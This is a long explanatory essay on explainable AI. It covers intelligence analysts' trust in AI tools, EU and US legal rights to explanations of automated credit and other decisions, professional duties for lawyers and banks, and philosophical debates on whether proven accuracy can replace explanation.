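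Software can check whether a draft has citations, or whether it puts confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. It is much harder to check whether the stated assumptions are the ones that support the conclusion. A language model that learned the standards could produce a report that formally meets them even though nobody had properly examined the judgment in it. The risk is greater when analysts are in a hurry. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, warns that systems that reward speed and readability can make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain.

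The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* is more hopeful. Finished reports usually leave out the alternatives the analyst considered and the doubts about sources. With AI tools, analysts could record each step of their work in a log that others can search and audit. The log would be valuable if it recorded which documents the analyst opened and which searches she ran. If a language model wrote up the reasoning afterwards, readers would have to check the log as carefully as the report.

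### What senior British officials wanted

Hughes and colleagues studied the people who receive intelligence assessments as well as those who write them. The researchers work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for ministers, commissioned the study. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials.

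They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented threat to election security. The officials received assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning classifier. The researchers had made up its outputs but kept them technically plausible.

The officials examined the AI-derived intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources people could understand. A minority wanted technical details, such as how developers had trained and evaluated the model. Others felt lost, including one who knew "so little about AI" that they did not feel confident enough to decide. The technically knowledgeable officials dominated parts of the discussion.

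The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. This is sensible, because an analyst can check for a convoy in another photograph, whereas finding out why it moved means ruling out other reasons. But a model can also be wrong about events, and the officials' greater trust would then make them more likely to accept the error. They also thought an AI output could justify further investigation but was not enough, on its own, for high-stakes action.

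Analysts want a model's findings corroborated, but this is hardest when the model finds patterns in more data than any person could read. Hughes and colleagues argue that because a model may find such patterns, refusing to use AI could breach the British standard of comprehensive coverage. If officials act on a model only when a human source agrees with it, they lose much of what it could add, and checking every output by hand could use up all the time the model saved. Still, when the decision might be to use force, requiring a second source seems well worth the delay.

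The researchers recommended presenting technical information in layers. The main report should be clear to readers without technical knowledge, with details of the system's performance and limits available on request, perhaps in an annex. An expert could give officials a short briefing before a high-stakes meeting. PHIA would write guidance on standard wording for a model's limitations and on when a report should mention AI at all. Most interviewees thought that a final report usually needed only to mention that AI had played a part. A longer description might lead readers to give the tool too much weight.

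For the main report, an analyst would reduce the technical measurements to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into a single rating of "statistical confidence". This rating would help determine the probability and confidence wording in the assessment. A busy minister needs something this simple. But the rating could hide poor performance in the conditions of the case, just as an overall error rate can in court, so the analyst would have to check for that before simplifying the figures.

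The study also proposed an accreditation programme. Every AI system used for intelligence analysis would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and its developers would have to record known biases and what they had done about them. Each agency would then decide whether a system suited a particular problem, using a process that was itself accredited.

The findings come from a small group of officials and a single invented scenario. No comparison group received the same intelligence from a human source, so the study cannot show how much of the officials' caution was due to AI. The officials also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study left out deliberate tampering with AI systems, which is a serious omission because intelligence targets have strong reasons to deceive those systems. Hughes and colleagues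 expected officials to want less assurance as AI became familiar, so the attitudes they found in early 2024 may already have changed.

PHIA published its current Common Analytical Standards in March 2025, but these are general standards, not the AI guidance the study recommended. Such guidance may exist in classified form. US Directive 505 resembles parts of the accreditation proposal, since it requires a central register of models and a process in each agency for approving a system for its intended use.

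### Why analysts accept or abandon a tool

*A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) examines real incidents, rather than exercises, in which people gained or lost trust in an AI tool used for intelligence work. It uses the Critical Incident Technique, a structured way of collecting accounts of specific past events. The paper reports that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. Most incidents involved at least two factors, so explainability alone seldom accounted for a change in trust. Trust also depended on other people, such as the tool's developers and those who used its outputs, and on whether the developers had involved the eventual users.

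CIMSEC's *Trustable AI*, an earlier account of the same research for naval intelligence, lists some of the possible factors the study set out to test. They include false alarms, which an explanation might help an analyst spot, and fear of losing one's job, which an explanation would not ease.

MITRE's *ELATE* (2024), a list of questions for organisations planning to use AI, includes two stories people told in this research. In one, the developers "knew the math behind it" but could not explain it to the users, who therefore could not act on the outputs. In the other, a team had built excellent models of political, military and economic conditions, but the programme ended because real operations could never supply enough data to make a prediction, a problem that even a perfect explanation would not have solved.

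This research is closer to real work than a laboratory experiment, but it relies on people's memories and measures trust rather than accuracy. An analyst may come to trust a poor tool because its explanations are convincing. The controlled experiments on over-reliance suggest this is a real danger.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced its explainable AI programme in 2016 with intelligence analysts in mind, and ended it in 2021. One of the programme's two main test problems involved an analyst who needs to know why software has recommended certain activity for investigation. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The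 managers also found explanations more helpful when the system was wrong, a more encouraging result than most of the experiments on over-reliance produced.

### Writing up an alert

Suppose an image classifier scans satellite pictures of missile garrisons for launchers outside the gates. It flags a picture of Site 14 with a score of 0.92. A hurried analyst might write:

> AI analysis shows with 92% confidence that Country A is preparing to launch a missile.

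The analyst has inferred an intention from the vehicles the classifier detected. She has also treated the score as a probability, which it may not be. Her sentence includes no source or alternative explanation, and a reader can't tell whether 92% is the likelihood of a launch or the strength of the evidence.

The tool's test record is a better starting point. Suppose launchers are outside in 20 of every 1,000 pictures, and the tool flags 18 of those 20. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, or about 20. So only 18 of its roughly 38 alerts, or about 47%, are correct.

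The analyst then finds an intercepted message that tells a unit at the site to prepare to move. Such messages are three times as common when launchers are leaving, and the tool had no access to this one. The odds rise from 18 to 20 to 54 to 20, a 73% chance that the launchers are out. In the past three years launchers have left this garrison 12 times, and only one of those departures ended in a launch. The chance of a launch is therefore about 73% × 1/12, or 6%. She could now write:

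> Missile launchers have probably left the garrison at Site 14. This is a change from last week's assessment that activity there was routine. An image-recognition tool flagged two long vehicles outside the gate on 3 May, but about half of its alerts are false. An intercepted message from the same day, which the tool did not use, told a unit at the site to prepare to move. This judgment assumes that the vehicles are launchers. If they are fuel trucks of a similar length, there is little sign of unusual activity. A launch in the next week is very unlikely. Launchers have left this garrison 12 times in three years, nine times for exercises, twice for repairs and once for a launch. An exercise is the most plausible explanation. Fuelling equipment beside the vehicles or a warning to aircraft would make a launch more likely. Confidence in both judgments is low, because the picture is unclear and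 12 departures are few to judge from.

An annex could give the tool's version, the date of its last test and its error rate in cloudy weather. A British analyst would have to choose between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" for the launch, because 6% falls between the two ranges.

The official can follow this report without knowing how the classifier works, but the judgment that the launchers have left still depends heavily on the classifier. The message alone would have raised the chance that they had left from 2% to only about 6%. If Country A had parked inflatable decoys outside the gate, the error rates measured on ordinary pictures would no longer apply. The analyst would then want to know which feature of this picture the classifier had responded to, and whether a decoy would share it.

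## What explanation is a client or customer owed?

A customer scored by a model usually had no say in choosing it and may not know it was used. If a lender refuses her, she needs to know what counted against her and whether the lender had its facts right. The law therefore gives customers rights to an explanation of a particular decision. A client has more power because it commissions the model, buys it or pays a professional for advice based on it, and can refuse to sign until it gets answers. Clients depend more on contracts, professional rules and regulators' guidance, which mostly concern a tool's testing and limits.

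A company can be owed an explanation and also owe one to others. For example, a bank that licenses a credit model is the developer's client, and the applicants are the bank's customers. The bank can tell applicants only what the developer has disclosed or what it has learned from its own tests of the model.

### From SCHUFA to a ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. It also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit agencies had an easy way to avoid both rules, which was to say that they only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision.

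The EU's Court of Justice closed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Without that rule, the customer could have nobody to ask, since the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score. The ruling did not settle how much the agency has to tell the customer.

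The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

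In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against the agency. CK had received only a score and a statement that the agency had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This didn't tell her what had counted against her. It was also hard to reconcile with the refusal, because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case.

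CK had won, but she still got no explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. She sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that the agency had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
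- the formula that produced the score;
- the value she had received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the agency has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier.

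The words "actually applied" require fidelity, and "intelligible" requires an explanation she can understand. The court also said the explanation must enable her to use her GDPR rights to give her point of view and contest the decision. A formula with 80 factors would be faithful but would not show her where to start. If the agency told her that she would have passed with two more years at the same address, she could check her address history and argue about whether it should matter.

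Still, unlike a simple explanation, the formula would let an expert recalculate the score from the customer's values, which the teachers in Houston could not do. The Vienna court thought nobody could verify the agency's account without the expert's full list, and it had good reason to worry, because the agency's earlier account was so hard to reconcile with the refusal. Under the ruling, "mere communication of an algorithm" is not enough, but this doesn't rule out giving the formula to someone who can check it.

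The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that a company cannot simply refuse a customer's request because the information contains trade secrets or other people's data. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

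An authority could, for example, run the formula on CK's data, confirm that it produces her score, and then give her the values for each factor but not the formula. This would protect the agency's business and still catch a false explanation. The authority would need staff who can do the work, and CK would have to trust their conclusion.

Arthur Cox advises companies to have a simple explanation ready, partly in the hope that they won't have to disclose their algorithms. Customers would get quicker answers, but a company trying to avoid disclosure may prefer a satisfying explanation to an accurate one.

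More than five years passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the case then went back to the court in Vienna. Few people would litigate that long over a €10 phone contract, so the right to an explanation will have little effect unless companies comply without a lawsuit or authorities act on complaints.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which legislators added late in drafting, as Górski notes. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system, called the deployer, must then explain the system's role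 in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

The trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Annex III also lists systems for uses such as recruitment, school admissions and public benefits.

Article 86 matters most where a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer sees a model's score, reads the file carefully and refuses the loan, the GDPR right may not apply, because the decision was not fully automated, but Article 86 could. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does.

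A third law, the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, gives borrowers a right to an explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. Member states must apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. Article 86 may therefore add more for job applicants and people seeking benefits than for borrowers.

Formally, Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although its status is hard to determine. The Austrian social ministry's consumer guide, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave that as the original start date. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpone the main rules for Annex III systems, in Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. They neither change nor postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future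 of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date stayed at 2 August 2026.

In practice, customers probably have nothing to enforce yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Chapter III, which has been postponed. Someone could argue that Article 86 already applies, because legislators left it off the list of provisions to delay and Annex III can be read without Chapter III. But Article 111, which was also amended, counts against this because it exempts high-risk systems in use before Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a lender that installs a model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public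 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. These are reasonable grounds for postponing certification but weaker grounds for postponing an explanation, because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant that software ranked her 40th and that nobody read applications ranked below 20th.

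BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines on Article 86 under which companies would explain significant decisions without being asked, and promptly say why if they think they owe no explanation. Both ideas would spare people like CK a lot of trouble. BEUC also wants the explanation to help consumers recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or poor validation. That is probably too much to expect from an explanation of one decision, since bias shows up only in the results for many applicants.

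### Grading explanation methods against the Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to find which explanation methods best suit the Act. Under their reading of Article 86, an explanation should name the factors that influenced the output and no others, stay much the same when the input barely changes, be short, and resist manipulation to some extent. They graded ten methods from 1 to 5 on these and other properties.

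For each method, the score under Article 86 is

score = (faithfulness + robustness + simplicity) ÷ 3

where each term is an average of the relevant grades, divided by 5. Resistance to manipulation counts half as much as stability within the robustness term. SHAP got 5 for leaving out irrelevant factors, 5 for including relevant ones, 4 for both stability and resistance to manipulation, and 3 for brevity. Its score is therefore (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.80, the highest of the ten. Anchors, which explains an output with a short if-then rule, came next with 0.68. The same formula gives 0.67 for DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals, and 0.40 for LIME.

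The ranking's reliability depends on the grades. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. They checked that the order at the top stayed the same under moderate changes to the legal weights, but they did not report a similar test for the grades.

SHAP's grades look too high. Its two 5s rest largely on its mathematical properties, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these properties do not guarantee an answer to the questions applicants ask. Slack and colleagues disguised models so that SHAP often failed to reveal their use of race, which is hard to reconcile with a 4 for resisting manipulation. If the two 5s were 3s, SHAP would score 0.67, the same as DiCE.

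This matters because the Court of Justice suggested a counterfactual, not an attribution. DiCE scored badly on stability because it can produce a different answer each time it runs. That is a problem for a regulator who wants to compare cases, but each answer may still be true and useful to an applicant. Sovrano and colleagues say their scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only for comparing the methods they graded.

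Methods of this kind cannot fully satisfy Article 86, which requires an account of the system's role in the procedure. Calculations on the model cannot show, for example, whether a loan officer read the file. Górski argues for a broad reading of "explanation" in law and proposes "justifiable AI" instead of the usual methods.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes the more modest proposal of attaching to each explanation a card stating its limits. It argues that such cards could help developers inform the organisations that use their systems. For a SHAP chart, the most valuable information on the card might be the reference group.

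### Refusal notices in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning was common, and it still does. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The rule applies whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision.

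The reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B says a lender need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. It also says more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. A typical notice is therefore a feature attribution without the numbers. It does not tell her how much longer she would have had to live at her address to be approved.

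The commentary lets a lender that uses a points system compare the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and this choice can change the reasons the lender gives. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 15 for payment history. People who just passed average 20 and 30 points, so her largest shortfall is in payment history (15 points, against 10 for income). All applicants average 28 and 31, which makes income her largest shortfall (18 points, against 16). Both notices would be lawful, but she might respond to them quite differently.

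The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, issued two circulars on how it applies to complex models. The 2022 circular said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them. The 2023 circular said that lenders may not simply tick the nearest item on the CFPB's sample form. If a lender refused someone because its model counted her profession against her, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

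The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 one. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) says the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing the documents.

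Lenders must still give reasons despite the withdrawal. The circulars interpreted the statute and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents in its notice. Lenders have lost the clearest federal statement on post-hoc explanations, and they may reasonably expect less enforcement. But a lender that relied on a SHAP chart that picked out the wrong reasons would still be sending inaccurate notices.

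Applicants also have rights over the data behind the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists rights of access and dispute under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, so an applicant can correct a payment wrongly recorded as missed even if she never learns how the model weighed it.

| | US refusal notice | GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
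| Decisions covered | Refusals of credit, however the lender decided | Fully automated decisions with serious effects, including scores on which another company draws strongly | Decisions with serious effects based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides |
| Who has to explain | The lender | The company responsible for the data processing, which may be a credit agency | The organisation that uses the system |
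| What the person learns | The principal reasons | Which data the company used, and how | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The European rights entitle people to a fuller explanation, but the American notice is easier to get. Lenders have to send it by a deadline after every refusal, while CK had to ask for an explanation and then go to court. The best arrangement would probably combine the two in an automatic notice that gives the main reasons and at least one change that would have reversed the decision.

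### What professionals owe their clients

A client needs to know whether their lawyer's advice is sound. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's model ethics rules to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state sets its own rules. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but they do not have to become experts in the technology. The opinion does not require them to explain how a network produced its text.

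How much of the output a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a tool that summarises many long contracts. If the lawyer has already compared its summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, she may not need to read all the rest.

A client can conclude less from such a test than she might assume. Suppose she checks 50 summaries chosen at random and finds no mistakes. If the tool's true error rate were 5.8%, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, so she cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, about 23 summaries would be wrong across 400 similar contracts. A client buying a company might accept that risk for routine supply contracts but insist that a lawyer read every loan agreement. To make that choice, she needs to know the size of the test and its result, neither of which she would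 learn from an account of how the model works.

Lawyers must disclose that they used such a tool if the client asks, and must raise it themselves if the output will influence a significant decision, such as one that depends on the likely outcome of a lawsuit. Before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users' inputs, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. To get that consent, the lawyer has to be able to explain where the information goes and who might see it.

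Banks face a similar question as buyers of models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk, meaning the harm a bank can suffer when a model is wrong or people misuse it. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means that people who understand the model, had no part in building it and have enough influence to force changes should look for its weaknesses.

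The guidance applies the same principle to models that a bank buys. The bank should ask the vendor for test results and known limitations, then compare the model's outputs with what happens to its own customers. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank can change the inputs and see how the outputs change, or compare the outputs with another model's. An explanation is one piece of evidence about whether the model is sound, and the bank still has to do the other checks even if the explanation is good. These checks are expensive for small banks, and in October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate every model each year.

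The amended AI Act will give some business clients a legal right to this kind of information. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general text-analysis tool to rank job applicants, the original developer must supply the necessary technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a prospective client should read the licence first. These provisions are also in the postponed chapter.

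### Who receives explanations inside companies

Companies that have explanations do not necessarily pass them on. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Most of the explanation methods in use served machine-learning engineers looking for faults in their own models, and few reached the people the models affected. Feature attributions were the most common type of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common attribution method.

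An attribution is more useful to engineers than to a refused applicant, because engineers can rerun the model to check the attribution and fix any fault they find. Some organisations worried that detailed explanations would reveal private information from the training data.

Thirty organisations are too few to show how common this pattern is, and the interviews took place before the recent European rulings gave companies a stronger reason to explain decisions to customers. Krishna and colleagues later interviewed data scientists, so their interviews show how developers use explanations but not whether customers receive them.

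Newer advice on compliance could preserve the divide. To provide the information that developers and deployers need under the AI Act, Sovrano and colleagues suggest showing users simpler rules or decision trees and keeping the SHAP results in the technical file. This is sensible as long as the simple version agrees with the detailed one. If they disagree, the engineers will have the more accurate account, and the person who has to act on the decision will have no way to know that theirs is less accurate.

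A bank can reduce that risk when it buys a model by requiring the vendor to provide, for every refusal, the inputs, the model version and one change to the inputs that would have reversed the output. The bank's staff could then rerun a sample of refusals with that change and check whether the model approves them. If it does not, the bank will know that the reasons it has been sending to customers are wrong.

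## Can proof of accuracy take the place of an explanation?

Draft Rule 707 would let a party make up for a missing explanation with validation studies, and the American Bar Association lets a lawyer rely on a tool that has done well on a sample of her own documents. Both rest on the assumption that proof of accuracy can partly replace an explanation. A bolder view is that it can fully replace one, so people should use a model that careful tests show is usually right, even if no one can say why it works.

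### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended a similar view about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood, but patients were still right to take both drugs.

London also thinks that explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials proved the theory false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer early, because those who took the supplements got cancer and died more often than those who did not.

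London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". He would still restrict each model to the tasks it has passed tests on, compare it with ordinary care in trials on real patients, and keep checking it afterwards, so that hospitals don't have to take a developer's word for its accuracy. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, describes London's point as the best objection to its position.

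The comparison with drugs has a weakness. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, includes the reply that a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city, whereas researchers often expect the results of drug trials to carry over. Lithium is the same substance in both hospitals, but a model may have learned something specific to the first hospital's scanner.

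In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The prediction matched the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

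London replies that the network had correctly learned to predict the risk of death under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. That seems right, but the case is still a reason not to rely on accuracy alone. More tests on similar records would have confirmed the pattern. Someone had to see how the network treated asthma to realise that the tests were measuring the wrong thing. A trial on real patients might also have exposed the danger, but perhaps only after some had died.

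### The aircraft with a record

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, compare two aircraft. One has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, while the other has a good flight record and no such explanation. Most people would board the one with the record.

They would be sensible to do so, but only if the record is long. A record of 100 safe flights, like the lawyer's 50 clean summaries, proves less than it seems to, because we still can't confidently rule out a 3% chance of a crash on each flight. Passengers on real airliners rely on much longer records and on engineers who understand the wings.

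In the AI Podcast interview *Peter Norvig*, Norvig says he prefers to talk about trust, validation and verification, with explanation as one tool for achieving them. For example, a bank might tell him that he lacked collateral when it really disliked his religion. He could not detect this from his own case, whether a computer or a person had made the decision, but comparing many cases might reveal it. He still wants an explanation and a chance to ask follow-up questions, so his view offers little support for replacing explanations altogether with proof of accuracy.

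The Boeing 737 MAX complicates the comparison. The type had been carrying passengers for more than a year when one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and software that relied on that single sensor pushed the nose down. Earlier safe flights were poor evidence about this danger because the software never received a false reading on most of them. An engineer who studied the design could have found the problem. Clancey (2019) said in a talk that adding an explanation module would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. That is probably right about a module that reports to the pilots in flight, but it doesn't apply to studying the design beforehand.

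### People are opaque too

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that people demand more transparency from machines than from each other. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but she can't observe the mental process that led to it, and her stated reasons may not be her actual ones. The paper cites research suggesting that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors in similar ways. It also describes an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if they were given a reason, even an empty one such as having to make copies.

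Everyday explanations refer to beliefs and aims. We might say that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she had overspent and was saving for a house, and people would accept this without asking about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want models to provide reasons of the same kind. For example, a car insurer might tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night.

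Their argument is narrower than London's. They support a right to an explanation but object to demands for a model's inner workings, especially where meeting those demands would mean using a worse model. They think the standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine is deciding. They would probably accept a stricter standard for machines if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

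The proposal works only if the practical reasons are true of the model. In 2018 Zerilli and colleagues were hopeful about post-hoc methods that estimate how much each input counted. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that common attribution methods can fail on even simple questions about what a model would do, so the insurer's "10% or less" is better supported than a list of influences.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) use the 737 MAX to argue against Zerilli and colleagues. Described in terms of beliefs and aims, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is fair, but to prevent the next crash an engineer has to know that the software relied on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and redesign software far more easily than a brain, which makes them more responsible for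 what it does.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives what may be a better reason for the double standard. It argues that human opacity is stable and much the same from person to person, while AI systems vary widely and change quickly. An image classifier might identify a horse from a copyright notice in the photo, but nobody needs to check whether a witness did the same. This reason is weaker for a single model that has stayed the same through years of testing, and the case for holding such a model to the same standard as people is fairly strong.

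### When an error rate misleads

Even a well-measured error rate can give the wrong impression in a particular case. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. Police compare a robber's picture with a gallery of 1,000,000 photographs, so they should expect about 10 false matches. Suppose also that the robber is in the gallery half the time, and that the program always finds him when he is. Then

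share of matches that are correct = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10) ≈ 5%

A prosecutor could truthfully say that the program makes one mistake in 100,000 comparisons, although only about 5% of its matches in such searches are correct. If the police used the same program to search a gallery of 10,000 photographs, they should expect 0.1 false matches, and about 83% of matches would be correct. If they used it to compare the picture with one suspect, who was already 50% likely to be the robber based on other evidence, a match would be correct more than 99.99% of the time.

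Showing a matched photograph to a witness may help less than it seems to. The search picks out the people in the gallery who look most like the robber, so an honest witness is unusually likely to identify an innocent person.

None of this is a good argument for explanations, because they would probably be much the same for all ten strangers. The court needs the right accuracy figure and the size of the gallery. London could accept that without changing his view.

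His view is harder to defend when nobody has measured the right figure. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of reasoning about mechanisms in medicine, warns that black boxes "fail silently" and that an algorithm moved to a new population may do harm before anyone notices. The readable models Rudin recommends can also fail in a new population, but someone who knows that population might spot a rule that makes no sense for it.

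### The gatecrasher

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised a case in which the statistics are right but a verdict based on them still seems wrong. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of admission. Nobody issued tickets, and nobody saw whether he paid. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Yet most people think the spectator should win.

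Cohen pointed out that if the organisers could win against him, they could win against everyone, and collect 1,000 admission fees when 499 people had already paid. This would still be the most accurate policy available, because finding against everyone produces 499 wrong verdicts, compared with 501 if the court finds for everyone.

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what the headcount lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that evidence about a person has to be causally connected with what he did, and the headcount would be the same whoever was accused. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the claim were false. If this spectator had paid, a witness would probably not have reported seeing him climb the fence, but the headcount would hardly have changed. They also argue that if courts rely on headcounts, buying a ticket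 gives nobody any protection, which weakens the incentive to buy one.

Martin Smith considers what would need explaining if the verdict were wrong. There should be a reason for an eyewitness's mistake, such as bad light or a grudge, but a verdict based on the headcount could be wrong for no special reason, because 499 spectators were innocent. Charles Nesson thought courts should deliver verdicts that the public can accept as statements of what happened, and a verdict based only on a 50.1% probability doesn't meet that standard.

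Others, including Frederick Schauer, accept statistical evidence. He argues that evidence about individuals is also a matter of probability, since courts believe an eyewitness only because eyewitnesses are often right. His objection is serious, particularly when the statistical evidence is much stronger than 50.1% and the alternative is a confused witness.

The test proposed by Enoch, Spectre and Fisher is the most useful for models because it separates two kinds of output. A face match depends on the defendant's own face. If he had not been the robber, the picture would have shown someone else, and the program would almost certainly not have matched it to him. A risk score such as COMPAS is closer to the headcount, because it is based on how often people with similar records later offended.

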